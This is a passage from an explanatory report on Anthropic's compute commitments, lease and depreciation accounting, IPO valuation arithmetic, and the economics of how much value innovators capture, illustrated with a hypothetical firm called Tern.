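EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026) reports a harsher calculation by the Financial Times, which applied a 20% after-tax return to the whole $900.9 billion and concluded that Anthropic would need $602 billion in revenue. That treats the commitments as money Anthropic has already invested. Most of them are closer to rent, which Anthropic will pay year by year as it uses the capacity, so it doesn't need to earn a 20% return today on a payment due in 2040. The $602 billion figure is therefore too demanding as a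 test of whether Anthropic can pay its bills.

### What changes when Anthropic leases the chips

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic commits to a building first and leases the chips for it later, instead of buying computing as a service. Leasing changes when the cost appears in the accounts, even if Anthropic pays the same amount.

American accounting rules treat a lease as similar to a purchase if it meets any of several tests, such as covering most of the equipment's useful life. Many companies take "most" to mean at least 75%. A five-year lease on chips that last six years covers 83% of their life, so it would pass this test, and the company would record part of the cost as interest.

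Suppose Tern needs computing that costs $10 million a year for five years. It can rent a service or lease the chips at 9% interest, paying at the end of each year.

| $ million | Rented service | Lease: charge for using up the chips | Lease: interest | Lease: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Year 2 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 10.7 |
| Year 3 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 2.3 | 10.1 |
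| Year 4 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 1.6 | 9.4 |
| Year 5 | 10.0 | 7.8 | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| Total | 50.0 | 38.9 | 11.1 | 50.0 |

Tern pays $50 million either way. But operating profit doesn't include interest, so leasing makes Tern's operating profit $2.2 million higher every year. Its net profit is lower in the early years and higher in the later ones, because the interest is largest when Tern owes the most.

An investor comparing Anthropic's operating margins in 2026 and 2028 could mistake this change for an improvement in the business. Comparing cash payments would avoid that mistake, but they can also mislead because Anthropic can pay some of its Broadcom fees with notes instead of cash, as the section on revenue described.

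A company doesn't record the debt from a lease on its balance sheet until the supplier makes the equipment or building available. At the end of June, Anthropic had $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started, and these appeared only in the notes to its accounts.

### Three years or six

A company that buys its chips has to estimate how long they will last. Suppose Tern buys $36 million of chips. It deducts $12 million a year from its profit if it expects them to last three years, and $6 million a year if it expects them to last six.

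| Cost deducted ($ million) | Three-year life | Six-year life, and the chips last | Six-year life, but Tern scraps them after three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Year 3 | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Years 4–6 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Tern has $20 million of revenue, $12 million of costs other than compute, and $4 million of costs for power and space. In the first year, it would report a loss of $8 million under the three-year assumption and $2 million under the six-year one, even though the business is the same. In the last column, Tern looks much healthier for two years and then has to deduct the remaining $18 million at once.

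Chips usually become obsolete before they break. Newer chips can do more work with the same electricity, so an old chip eventually costs more to run than its output is worth. That can take a long time when computing is scarce, because customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones. A chip's useful life therefore depends on future demand, and even a company's honest estimate of it can be badly wrong.

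For every $10 billion of chips Anthropic owned, depreciation would cost it $3.3 billion a year if the chips lasted three years and $1.7 billion if they lasted six. The difference is about as large as its adjusted operating profit for the first half of 2026.

When Anthropic leases chips for five years and then has to return them, it generally spreads the cost over no more than five years. The owner bears the risk of what the chips will be worth afterwards. In its March 2025 prospectus, CoreWeave, which rents out chips, assumed a six-year life for its equipment, while its customer contracts lasted about four years on average. It was therefore counting on finding someone to rent the chips for about two more years.

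### The same contracts in the suppliers' accounts

A supplier's backlog, the sales it has signed but not yet delivered, includes its buyers' commitments, so its filings can reveal terms that a buyer has kept private. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed terms of its deal with Anthropic in May 2026, five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage, which covers the $1.25 billion monthly fee, a discount for the first two months and the 90-day exit for either party.

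Three years at that rate comes to $45 billion. But if Anthropic gave notice, it would owe only about $3.75 billion, a twelfth of that. The two companies have since signed further deals, bringing the maximum to $120.5 billion. Any total of compute commitments therefore depends heavily on whether it counts the maximum or only the amount Anthropic couldn't avoid.

It isn't clear how Anthropic's schedule treats its SpaceX payments, which would total at least $15 billion over a year. According to Radar Digital, only $4.3 billion of the payments due in the twelve months after September come from agreements that are conditional or that a party can end. Anthropic must either be treating most of the SpaceX payments as firm or counting only those due during the notice period.

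The 90-day exit protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX can use it too. SpaceX might want the chips back for its own models, or find a customer willing to pay more. That would be most likely if demand keeps rising and chips run short, when Anthropic would struggle to replace them.

CoreWeave's prospectus shows how a smaller supplier uses such contracts to finance chips. The company signs a multi-year take-or-pay contract with a customer, borrows against it to buy the equipment, and repays the loan from the customer's payments. Its revenue in 2024 was $1.9 billion, and at the end of that year it had about $15 billion of contracted sales still to deliver and about $8 billion of debt. Two customers supplied 77% of its 2024 revenue, and if either failed to pay, CoreWeave would still owe its lenders.

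These figures are nearly two years old, and CoreWeave has signed much larger deals since, but the dependence on a few buyers now extends across the industry. AIStockWire counted $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing, with "up to" deals included at their maximum value. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion and Anthropic for $671.5 billion, together 89% of the total. AIStockWire counted roughly $300 billion for Oracle, the software and cloud company, all of it from OpenAI. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of Oracle's backlog is firm.

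### When suppliers guarantee the loans

Lenders are wary of financing chips for a company as young as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would cope with changes in technology, competition or regulation, so they would normally demand a higher return. Broadcom and Google have longer records and earn money from many other customers. They also profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom helps produce.

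One deal worked as follows:

1. Investors lent money to a company that exists only to own the chips, known as a special-purpose vehicle.
2. The vehicle bought TPUs and leased them to Anthropic.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers part of the lenders' losses.

The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, according to capefearadvisors. The guarantee lowers the interest rate without requiring Broadcom to lend the money. Google and Broadcom have also protected lenders against missed payments by Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs data centres for Anthropic.

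A newer plan, announced the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, uses the same kind of vehicle to finance $63 billion of Broadcom equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Banks Announce $63 Billion Financing Arrangement for Anthropic* (2026).

Broadcom's exposure also includes up to $42 billion in notes that it will accept in place of rent. Rijo found that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*).

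If the two arrangements cover different equipment, Broadcom could be owed or liable for as much as $71 billion because of one customer, not counting the newer plan. It would be most likely to have to pay if demand for AI fell sharply, which would also hurt its chip sales. Guarantees like these make lenders less likely to lose money if Anthropic fails. They don't reduce what Anthropic owes, and they may have let it commit to more than lenders would otherwise have allowed.

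### Reselling or delaying the capacity

The scarcity of computing is the main reason to worry less about these contracts. Anthropic said in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded the computing it had available. If Anthropic ordered too much, it might be able to rent out the surplus. SpaceX already rents Anthropic capacity in data centres that it built for its own AI models.

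If Anthropic didn't need 30% of the capacity it must pay for in the year to September 2027, the unneeded capacity would cost it about $21 billion. If it could resell all of that capacity at half price, it would lose a little under $11 billion, which it could afford.

Reselling surplus computing capacity would give Anthropic good protection against losing customers to a competitor but weak protection against an industry-wide slump. If customers left for OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more computing and might take over the capacity. If businesses everywhere decided that AI wasn't worth the price, the few companies big enough to absorb Anthropic's surplus would be trying to get rid of their own. Anthropic's cloud contracts would also have to permit resale, and it hasn't published them.

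Delaying part of the bill is a more dependable option. Anthropic wrote that its strategy is to secure data centres early "while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Chips and related equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully. If demand weakened before Anthropic had ordered the chips for a new data centre, it could put off most of the spending on that data centre. It would still have to pay for the building, and for the electricity if it had signed a take-or-pay power contract. It couldn't put off payments on the five-year leases it has already signed.

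## What the share price assumes about future profit

Anyone who buys Anthropic shares takes on part of those future compute bills in return for part of any profit that remains. In November 2026 investors paid $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, even though it had made an operating loss in the previous quarter. Nearly all of the price therefore reflects profits that Anthropic hasn't earned yet.

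### Market value, fully diluted value and multiples

Suppose Tern has 10 million shares trading at $50. Its market value is the share price times the number of shares, or $500 million. Tern has also promised 2 million more shares to employees and lenders. Its fully diluted value includes those shares, for a total of $600 million.

The price-to-revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its revenue. Tern's is 25 based on its market value and last year's revenue of $20 million, or 30 based on its fully diluted value. With December's run-rate of $45 million, the multiple on market value is 11.

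The gap between the two values is large at Anthropic. On 3 December, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, put its market value at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $118.86, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives a fully diluted value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price, which implies about 18.1 billion shares. The larger count is the better one for a new buyer to use, because Anthropic's future profit will be split among all 18.1 billion.

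Neither value measures how much good a company does today. If Tern's rivals went bankrupt and Tern doubled its prices, Tern would be worth more and the law firms would be worse off. If someone released a free model that wrote equally good letters, the law firms would gain and Tern's shares might become worthless.

### From $965 billion to about $2 trillion

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). The table lists later valuations, and those from November onwards are calculated using 18.1 billion shares. The run-rates for February and May come from PitchBook, and the later rows all use the $81 billion Anthropic reported for the end of October.

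| Date in 2026 | Value of the company | Revenue run-rate | Multiple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February, funding round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May, funding round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| 18 November, offer price of $83 | $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
| 19 November, first close at about $97 | $1.75 trillion | $81 billion | 22 |
| Late November, low of $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | $81 billion | 16 |
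| 4 December, morning price of $114.44 | $2.07 trillion | $81 billion | 26 |

From February to the November offering, Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled while its revenue run-rate rose almost sixfold, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales.

In August some of Anthropic's backers told the Financial Times that they expected a valuation of $2 trillion or more, Gerut (2026) reported for Fortune. That was about 33 times the roughly $60 billion of sales expected for 2026, according to Buntz (2026) in *Anthropic backers eye $2 trillion valuation. Its projected Q2 revenue was $10.9B*. Bankers and investors preferred to use revenue for 2028, which Anthropic projected at $190–200 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026). A valuation of $2 trillion is about 10 times that figure. Outlook Business noted that backers of Cerebras and SpaceX had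 also used revenue forecasts for 2028 or later.

The offering price was below the August talk but above Anthropic's own range of $70–78. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83, for $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks then used their option to buy 147 million more, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and selling shareholders received the rest. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) also reported selling $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. All seven sell chips, chip components or computing, so Anthropic will probably spend some of that money buying from them.

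Anthropic therefore raised about twice the $56–63 billion it had planned to raise as of the day before pricing. If its revenue stayed at October's rate, the extra money would let it cover its committed compute bills for nearly four years instead of three.

Anthropic's shares rose as much as 34% on their first day of trading and closed 17% above the offer price (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At the day's high the company was worth more than $2 trillion (Bonifacic 2026, *Anthropic is now a public company worth more than $1 trillion*). The following week the shares fell to $73.85, below the offer price, before recovering to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek 2026, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*). On the morning of 4 December they reached a record $124.17, then dropped to $114.44 within minutes of the opening (the Chinese technology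 site 钛媒体, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*).

Anthropic's shares rose 68% from their low to their record in less than two weeks, and the company published no quarterly results in that time. Part of the buying may have been unrelated to profit, because Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December and funds that copy an index have to buy its members at whatever price they trade.

SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion, Gerut reported. Investors valued OpenAI at about $852 billion as of that month, and its latest, reduced target for a private valuation is $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). A target is weaker evidence than a price because nobody has paid it. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, so the target is about 25 times revenue, close to Anthropic's multiple on 4 December.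 OpenAI's multiple would be a little lower if it recorded partner sales the way Anthropic does.

### Working backwards from $1.5 trillion

An investor can start from the price and calculate the profit that would justify it.

1. Shares are risky, so suppose the investor wants a return of 12% a year for ten years. Each dollar has to become $3.11, because 1.12 multiplied by itself ten times is 3.11. Anthropic's value therefore has to grow from $1.5 trillion to $4.66 trillion by late 2036.
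2. Suppose buyers in 2036 will pay 25 times a year's profit. Anthropic then needs a yearly profit of $4.66 trillion divided by 25, or $186 billion.
3. Suppose Anthropic keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit after all its costs and taxes. It then needs revenue of $745 billion.

In one line:

revenue needed = price today × (1 + yearly return)¹⁰ ÷ (final multiple × profit margin)

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 25% a year for ten years to reach $745 billion, about nine times its run-rate in October 2026. For comparison, Gerut gave Nvidia's annual profit as $120.1 billion, on revenue of $215.9 billion. The calculation leaves out dividends, but Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic plans none.

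Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

| Assumption changed | Yearly profit needed | Revenue needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $186 billion | $745 billion |
| 8% yearly return instead of 12% | $130 billion | $518 billion |
| 15% yearly return | $243 billion | $971 billion |
| Final value of 35 times profit instead of 25 | $133 billion | $532 billion |
| Final value of 15 times profit | $311 billion | $1,242 billion |
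| 35% profit margin instead of 25% | $186 billion | $532 billion |
| 15% profit margin | $186 billion | $1,242 billion |
| 1% more shares every year | $206 billion | $823 billion |
| Price of $2.07 trillion instead of $1.5 trillion | $257 billion | $1,029 billion |

The profit margin matters most. The final multiple has the same effect in the formula, but investors have long records of what large, mature companies sell for, while no AI developer has yet had a mature profit margin. Sacra noted that Anthropic's operating margin was −3% in the third quarter, or 15% on its adjusted measure. Nvidia keeps about 56% of its revenue as profit. At that margin, Anthropic would need only $335 billion of revenue, but no amount of revenue would be enough if it never made a profit.

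The multiple of 25 is also generous. It makes sense if buyers in 2036 see Anthropic as a safe company and accept a return of about 7% a year. If they still wanted 12%, they would pay 25 times profit only if they expected profit to grow by nearly 8% a year forever, which is impossible because Anthropic would eventually outgrow the world economy. If they wanted 12% and expected long-run growth of 3%, they would pay about 11 times profit, and Anthropic would need $1.6 trillion of revenue.

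Share dilution is a smaller problem. The fully diluted count already includes the shares Anthropic has promised, so only future ones matter. In the third quarter, Anthropic recorded about $3.1 billion of non-cash charges for share pay and donations. If it settled all such charges in shares at the offer price, the share count would grow by about 0.8% a year. Selling shares to pay for computing could add much more, as the new shares Anthropic sold in November alone were about 8% of the total. If the share count grew by 2% a year, the revenue needed would rise to $909 billion.

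Errors in these assumptions compound when they push the required revenue in the same direction. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year and expects a multiple of 15 and a margin of 15% would need Anthropic to reach $2.7 trillion of revenue. One who accepts 8% a year and expects a multiple of 35 and a margin of 35% would need only $264 billion, not far above the company's projection for 2028.

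Several people published similar calculations before the offering. The trading platform Webull cited Chan Ahn, who assumed a price of $2 trillion, a 10% return, a 25% margin and a multiple of 25. Ahn concluded that Anthropic would need about $725 billion of revenue by 2036, or $950 billion at a 13% return. The formula above gives $830 billion at a 10% return. Ahn's figure is probably lower because it also counts the cash Anthropic earns before 2036.

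capefearadvisors turned the question round and asked what return a buyer would earn at $2 trillion. The newsletter assumed that after next year Anthropic's revenue would grow as fast as Alphabet's did in its best decade. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4–13.9% a year. If it is $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5%, less than the roughly 5% available on US government bonds. Anthropic's October run-rate was already $81 billion, so the low case requires growth to stop almost at once. But the fully diluted price on 4 December was about $2 trillion, so the calculation applies to people buying now.

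### The $30 trillion market

Companies selling shares often estimate their total addressable market, the revenue they would earn if they won every possible customer. Two months before the filing, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. That is about the size of the US economy. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) compares the estimate with those Uber and SpaceX used for their earlier listings. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysts described the figure as being as much marketing as calculation.

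Software budgets are about $1 trillion a year worldwide, so a total that large has to include the cost of work that people do now. Trefis' *Anthropic At $1 Trillion May Actually Be Cheap* (2026) defends this method. Trefis argues that when a hospital uses Claude to process insurance claims, the right comparison is the pay of the staff who used to process them, because the hospital would otherwise have spent the money on that staff.

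This is a reasonable way to estimate how much work AI could do, but it overstates what the seller could earn. Suppose law firms spend $10 million a year on letter-writing software and $200 million on clerks who write letters. Tern could say that its market is $200 million. But the firms will only replace their clerks if Tern is cheaper, and competitors will push the price down further. If Tern charges a tenth of what the clerks cost, it would earn $20 million a year even if every firm became a customer. It might earn more if lower prices led firms to send more letters.

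The $745 billion of revenue from the backward calculation is 2.5% of a $30 trillion market and 75% of the software market. Trefis also cites an older estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion of productivity a year. Anthropic's revenue would be 17–29% of that, but this comparison doesn't show whether sellers of a new technology can usually charge for so much of its value. The $30 trillion figure is of little use to an investor because almost any revenue forecast looks modest beside it.

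### Why published valuations range from $144 billion to $1.5 trillion

| Who, and when in 2026 | Value | Revenue assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Constructs, October | Perhaps $144 billion | – |
| PitchBook's low case, June | $180–290 billion | $150–200 billion in 2030 |
| PitchBook's middle case, June | $550–875 billion | $250–350 billion in 2030 |
| PitchBook's high case, June | $1.15–1.65 trillion | $400–500 billion in 2030 |
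| Aswath Damodaran, October | $1.48 trillion | About $1 trillion in 2036 |

New Constructs, an investment research firm, called Anthropic's offering the most ridiculous of 2026. It calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require Anthropic to earn twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 (Dina, 2026, *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*). The formula above gives almost the same answer, $248 billion. New Constructs therefore agrees with the optimists about the arithmetic but thinks profits on that scale are implausible.

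Its $144 billion valuation is hard to defend now. With the same 12% return, multiple of 25 and 25% margin, it implies revenue of about $72 billion in 2036, less than Anthropic's current run-rate. Anthropic also held $122 billion of cash and short-term investments before the offering, so the valuation leaves around $22 billion for the business itself. That could be right only if growth stopped or the compute contracts lost a great deal of money.

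Damodaran, a New York University finance professor known for valuing companies, published his valuation of Anthropic two days after the company filed. 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026) lists his inputs: about $1 trillion of revenue in 2036, an operating margin of 27.5%, a required return of 9.74%, and $3 of extra revenue for each dollar invested. After tax at about 25%, that margin leaves roughly $206 billion of profit. He expects more revenue than the backward calculation requires, but a lower margin.

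The assumption that each dollar invested brings in $3 of revenue looks optimistic. It implies that Anthropic could grow to $1 trillion of revenue by investing about $310 billion, but by June the company had already signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. If most of the lease payments count as running costs, though, they belong in the margin rather than the investment figure.

*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) gives Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 as more than $8 billion instead of $0.7 billion, because it removes only the charge on convertible notes from the net loss. The error probably has little effect on the paper's valuation of Anthropic, which depends mostly on forecasts for the 2030s. The paper forecasts 2036 revenue of $1.5 trillion in its best case and $200 billion in its worst. If value rose in proportion to revenue, Anthropic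 would be worth about $2.2 trillion in the best case and $300 billion in the worst.

PitchBook and Damodaran disagree mainly about how long Anthropic will keep growing fast. If Anthropic's revenue grew steadily to Damodaran's figure of $1 trillion in 2036, it would be about $220 billion in 2030, which is below PitchBook's middle case. Damodaran's valuation is still far higher because he allows six more years of fast growth after 2030, while PitchBook assumes that growth drops to 3% a year. PitchBook also requires a 12% return. Using 12% would cut Damodaran's valuation to about $1.2 trillion even if Anthropic's value in 2036 stayed the same.

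PitchBook's cases also depend on gross margin. The 85% margin in the prospectus is far above the 55% that PitchBook's high case requires, but PitchBook also subtracted research compute to reach its own estimate of 44%. Calculated that way, the third-quarter margin was 42%, which is in the range for PitchBook's middle case. If most research is a cost of staying in business, the lower margin is the better guide to profit in the 2030s.

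Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, argues in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) that such a model may be useful for an electricity utility but that nobody can forecast the cash flows of a company whose main product is a few years old. His own valuation is under $1 billion. He jokes that the difference between $1 trillion and $1.5 trillion probably comes from assuming 3.5% growth forever instead of 3%. That exaggerates the effect, since at a 12% return the change raises the final value by about 6%. But he is right that the inputs matter more than the mathematics, as Damodaran's range for 2036 revenue shows.

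All of these models also assume that Anthropic will try to maximize profit for its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Damodaran complains that this status lets the company do almost anything with investors' money, and that the founders' 50.1% of the vote leaves public shareholders with no influence. Even if Anthropic could earn $186 billion a year, shareholders couldn't force the founders to pursue that profit or pay it out.

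## The difference between the value a technology creates and the revenue it earns

Share prices and company accounts reflect only the seller's part of the gains from a technology. A technology can therefore benefit the public greatly while the companies that built it go bankrupt, or make its developers rich while adding little to what people already had.

### Who holds the gain from one tool

Suppose a salaried programmer at a consulting firm pays $200 a month for a coding tool that saves ten hours of work a month. The programmer values free time at $50 an hour, so would have paid up to $500. Running the tool costs the seller $40 a month.

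At first the employer doesn't know about the tool, and the programmer goes home early. The programmer gains $300, the $500 the tool is worth minus its $200 price, which economists call consumer surplus. The seller gains $160, the $200 price minus the $40 running cost, which is producer surplus. Producer surplus excludes what the seller spent developing the tool, so a company can have a large one and still lose money, as Tern does.

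The employer then finds out, takes over the subscription and fills the ten hours with extra client work at $100 an hour. The programmer is back to working a full month and has gained nothing. The employer collects $1,000, pays $200 for the tool and keeps $800.

Next, a rival releases an equally good tool for $50 a month. The employer switches and saves $150 a month. The original seller loses the customer, and the rival keeps $10 a month after its running cost of $40.

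Finally, other consulting firms buy the tool too and compete for the same clients, until the firm can charge only $100 for the extra work instead of $1,000.

| Monthly gain | Tool's seller | Programmer | Employer | Clients | Total | Seller's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programmer keeps the free time | $160 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $460 | 35% |
| Employer bills the hours | $160 | $0 | $800 | $0 | $960 | 17% |
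| Rival charges $50 | $10 | $0 | $950 | $0 | $960 | 1% |
| Consulting firms compete | $10 | $0 | $50 | $900 | $960 | 1% |

The last column shows value capture before development costs. The tool does the same work in the last three rows, but the price cut reduces the seller's revenue by 75% and its surplus by 94%. Judged by its seller's accounts, the tool would seem to have become much less useful.

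The table leaves out spillovers, which are gains or losses to anyone who neither buys nor sells the product. If the programmer uses the tool to repair free software, thousands of other companies benefit and pay nothing. If the tool writes code with a security hole and a hospital's records leak, the patients bear a loss.

A lower price also attracts new buyers. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a survey of how economic historians value inventions, gives the standard formula for the change in consumer surplus. If demand follows a straight line, it is:

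gain to buyers = price cut × old quantity + ½ × price cut × extra quantity

Suppose 100 programmers buy the tool at $200 a month, and 300 buy it when the price falls to $50. The original buyers save $150 each, or $15,000. The 200 new buyers gain $75 each on average, another $15,000. Revenue falls from $20,000 to $15,000, and producer surplus falls from $16,000 to $3,000. Buyers are $30,000 better off and sellers are $13,000 worse off, so society gains $17,000 a month even though revenue falls.

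### Why revenue is neither a floor nor a ceiling

The benefit of a technology can exceed the revenue it earns, because most buyers would have paid more than they did and some users, such as a student who learns algebra from a free chatbot, pay nothing.

Revenue is usually a minimum measure of the buyer's own benefit, since an employer who chooses to spend $200 on a tool presumably values it at $200 or more. That doesn't mean society is $200 better off, because providing the tool uses up chips, electricity and labour, and because the buyer may have had a nearly equal alternative.

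Robert Fogel, an American economic historian, argued in the 1960s that railways could have become universal even if they were only slightly cheaper than canals. If canals would carry 100 million tons at $10 a ton and railways charge $9.90, the railways take all the traffic and earn $990 million, but shippers save only $10 million. Canal companies would have earned that $990 million if there were no railways.

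Harm to third parties can make a technology's net benefit negative. A program that writes scam messages might earn its maker $1 million and cost the victims $20 million. Two opposing law firms might each pay $200 a month for a tool that writes longer court filings. The seller earns $400 a month, but neither firm gains an advantage over the other, and the judge has more to read.

Adding up revenue across a whole industry also counts some money more than once. The tool's seller pays $40 of its $200 to a cloud company, which pays some of that to a chipmaker. All three report what they receive as revenue, so the total is more than the $200 the customer spent.

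### Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2%

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, tried to measure value capture for the whole American economy in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). The name comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described the temporary profits a company makes by being first with something new. Nordhaus's model works roughly as follows:

1. An invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $9.
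2. The innovator keeps a share of the saving by charging slightly more than $9. Nordhaus estimated this share at about 7%, so the price is $9.07.
3. Competitors catch up, and the innovator's share shrinks. Nordhaus put the decline at about 20% a year, so the 7 cents falls below 1 cent within about ten years.
4. Buyers keep the rest of the saving for as long as the product is in use.

The innovator's share of the whole gain, in simplified form, is:

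share kept = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly decline)

The discount rate, here net of economic growth, makes a dollar saved in the future count for less than a dollar saved today. A rate of about 9% reproduces Nordhaus's result, since 7% × 9 ÷ 29 is about 2.2%.

| Assumption changed | Share the innovator keeps |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| Initial share of 50% instead of 7% | 16% |
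| Yearly decline of 5% instead of 20% | 4.5% |
| Discount rate of 4% instead of 9% | 1.2% |

Nordhaus used data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profit margins barely moved when productivity grew quickly, but they should have widened noticeably if companies had kept most of the gains from innovation. He calculated that innovation added only about 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital.

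The estimate is an average, so it can't predict a particular company's profit. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, repeated the estimate for major industries and again found that companies captured a minuscule share of the value they created. Some inventors in those industries still became billionaires, and others went bankrupt.

The 2% also covers only extra profit from innovation, leaving out the ordinary return investors expect and the salaries of the inventors. The calculation attributes productivity growth to business innovation, although some of it comes from universities and a better-educated workforce. If half of it came from those sources, and buyers received all of that half, companies would have captured about 4% of the gains they were responsible for. Official statistics miss many improvements in quality and nearly everything that is free, which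 pushes the true share down. The data also end before smartphones and before most of the growth of online advertising.

A company can earn a very good return while keeping only a small share of the value it creates. If it spends $1 billion on research and creates $200 billion of gains, keeping 2% would quadruple its money. Investors overpay when they value the company as if it will keep most of the $200 billion. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the 2004 paper, suggests that this mistake may explain part of the technology-stock bubble of the late 1990s.

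### Teece on why imitators and partners often win

Nordhaus measured how much value innovators keep on average, but his model doesn't explain why some keep far more than others. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, gives an explanation that business schools still teach.

The British company EMI invented the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. Teece calls it the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays in 1895. EMI began selling the scanner in the United States in 1973, but it lost its lead within six years and left the business within eight, and later entrants took the profits.

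How much an inventor earns from a technology depends first on how easily others can copy the product. Patents protect new chemicals and simple machines fairly well, but competitors can often design around other patents at modest cost. Trade secrets work only if the company can sell the product without revealing how it's made. When copying is hard, the inventor has time to fix mistakes and find partners. Universal Oil Products, for example, developed refining processes and licensed them to oil companies. In petrochemicals, a licensee may also depend on the inventor for a catalyst that it can't reproduce by analysing a sample, so breaking the agreement could shut down its plant.

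When a product is easy to copy, it matters when a company enters the market. Early on, companies sell very different designs, and nobody knows which one customers will prefer. De Havilland's Comet jet airliner entered service in 1952, about six years before the Boeing 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and de Havilland had already committed to producing it. Imitators can learn from such failures and launch an improved version just before the market settles on a standard design.

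After that, companies compete on price, and profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, which are the other things needed to make and sell the product, such as factories, a sales force or repair shops. Owners of specialised assets can demand a large share of the profit because those assets are scarce, whereas anyone can rent general-purpose ones. An inventor with an excellent scanner but no hospital service network has to share the profit with a company that has one, or build a network while imitators race to do the same.

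Teece cites the IBM personal computer, released in 1981, as an example of a follower that won. Its technology wasn't advanced, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 machines by the end of 1984. The later history fits his theory even better, because other manufacturers copied the machine while Microsoft and Intel controlled the operating system and the processor that every copy needed. IBM eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo.

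### General-purpose technologies and underinvestment

It is fairly easy to see who gained from the CAT scanner because it has one main use. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg studied technologies with thousands of uses in *General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?* (1995). They defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most of the economy, keeps getting better, and makes inventing things in other industries more worthwhile. Their main example was the semiconductor.

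Suppose a better chip would cost $100 million to develop, earn the chip company $60 million before that cost, and bring its customers $500 million of gains. The company won't build the chip, even though society would be $460 million better off if it did. Charging more would help only if the company knew how much each customer would gain and could stop competitors from undercutting it.

A chip creates most of its value only after other companies invent something that uses it, but those companies don't receive all the benefits of their inventions. When a hospital-software company writes a better program, demand for chips rises and the chip company gets the resulting profit. The chip company then has more reason to improve its chips, which also helps banks and toy makers. The software company receives nothing for these benefits to others, so, like the chip company, it invests less than would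 be best for everyone.

Both sides can get stuck waiting for each other to invest. Suppose a better chip would earn the chip company $110 million if new software exists and $60 million if it doesn't. The software costs $50 million to write and would earn $60 million with the better chip or $30 million without it. Both companies profit if both invest, but a company that invests alone loses money. A large, reliable customer can persuade them to go ahead. In the early years of integrated circuits, the American military and space programmes did this by buying chips at prices few private customers would have paid.

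The theory doesn't show that every general-purpose technology gets too little investment. Companies also invest to take profits from rivals, although society gains nothing from the transfer. This can lead them to build too much, as it did with railways.

### Railways, where passengers gained and investors lost

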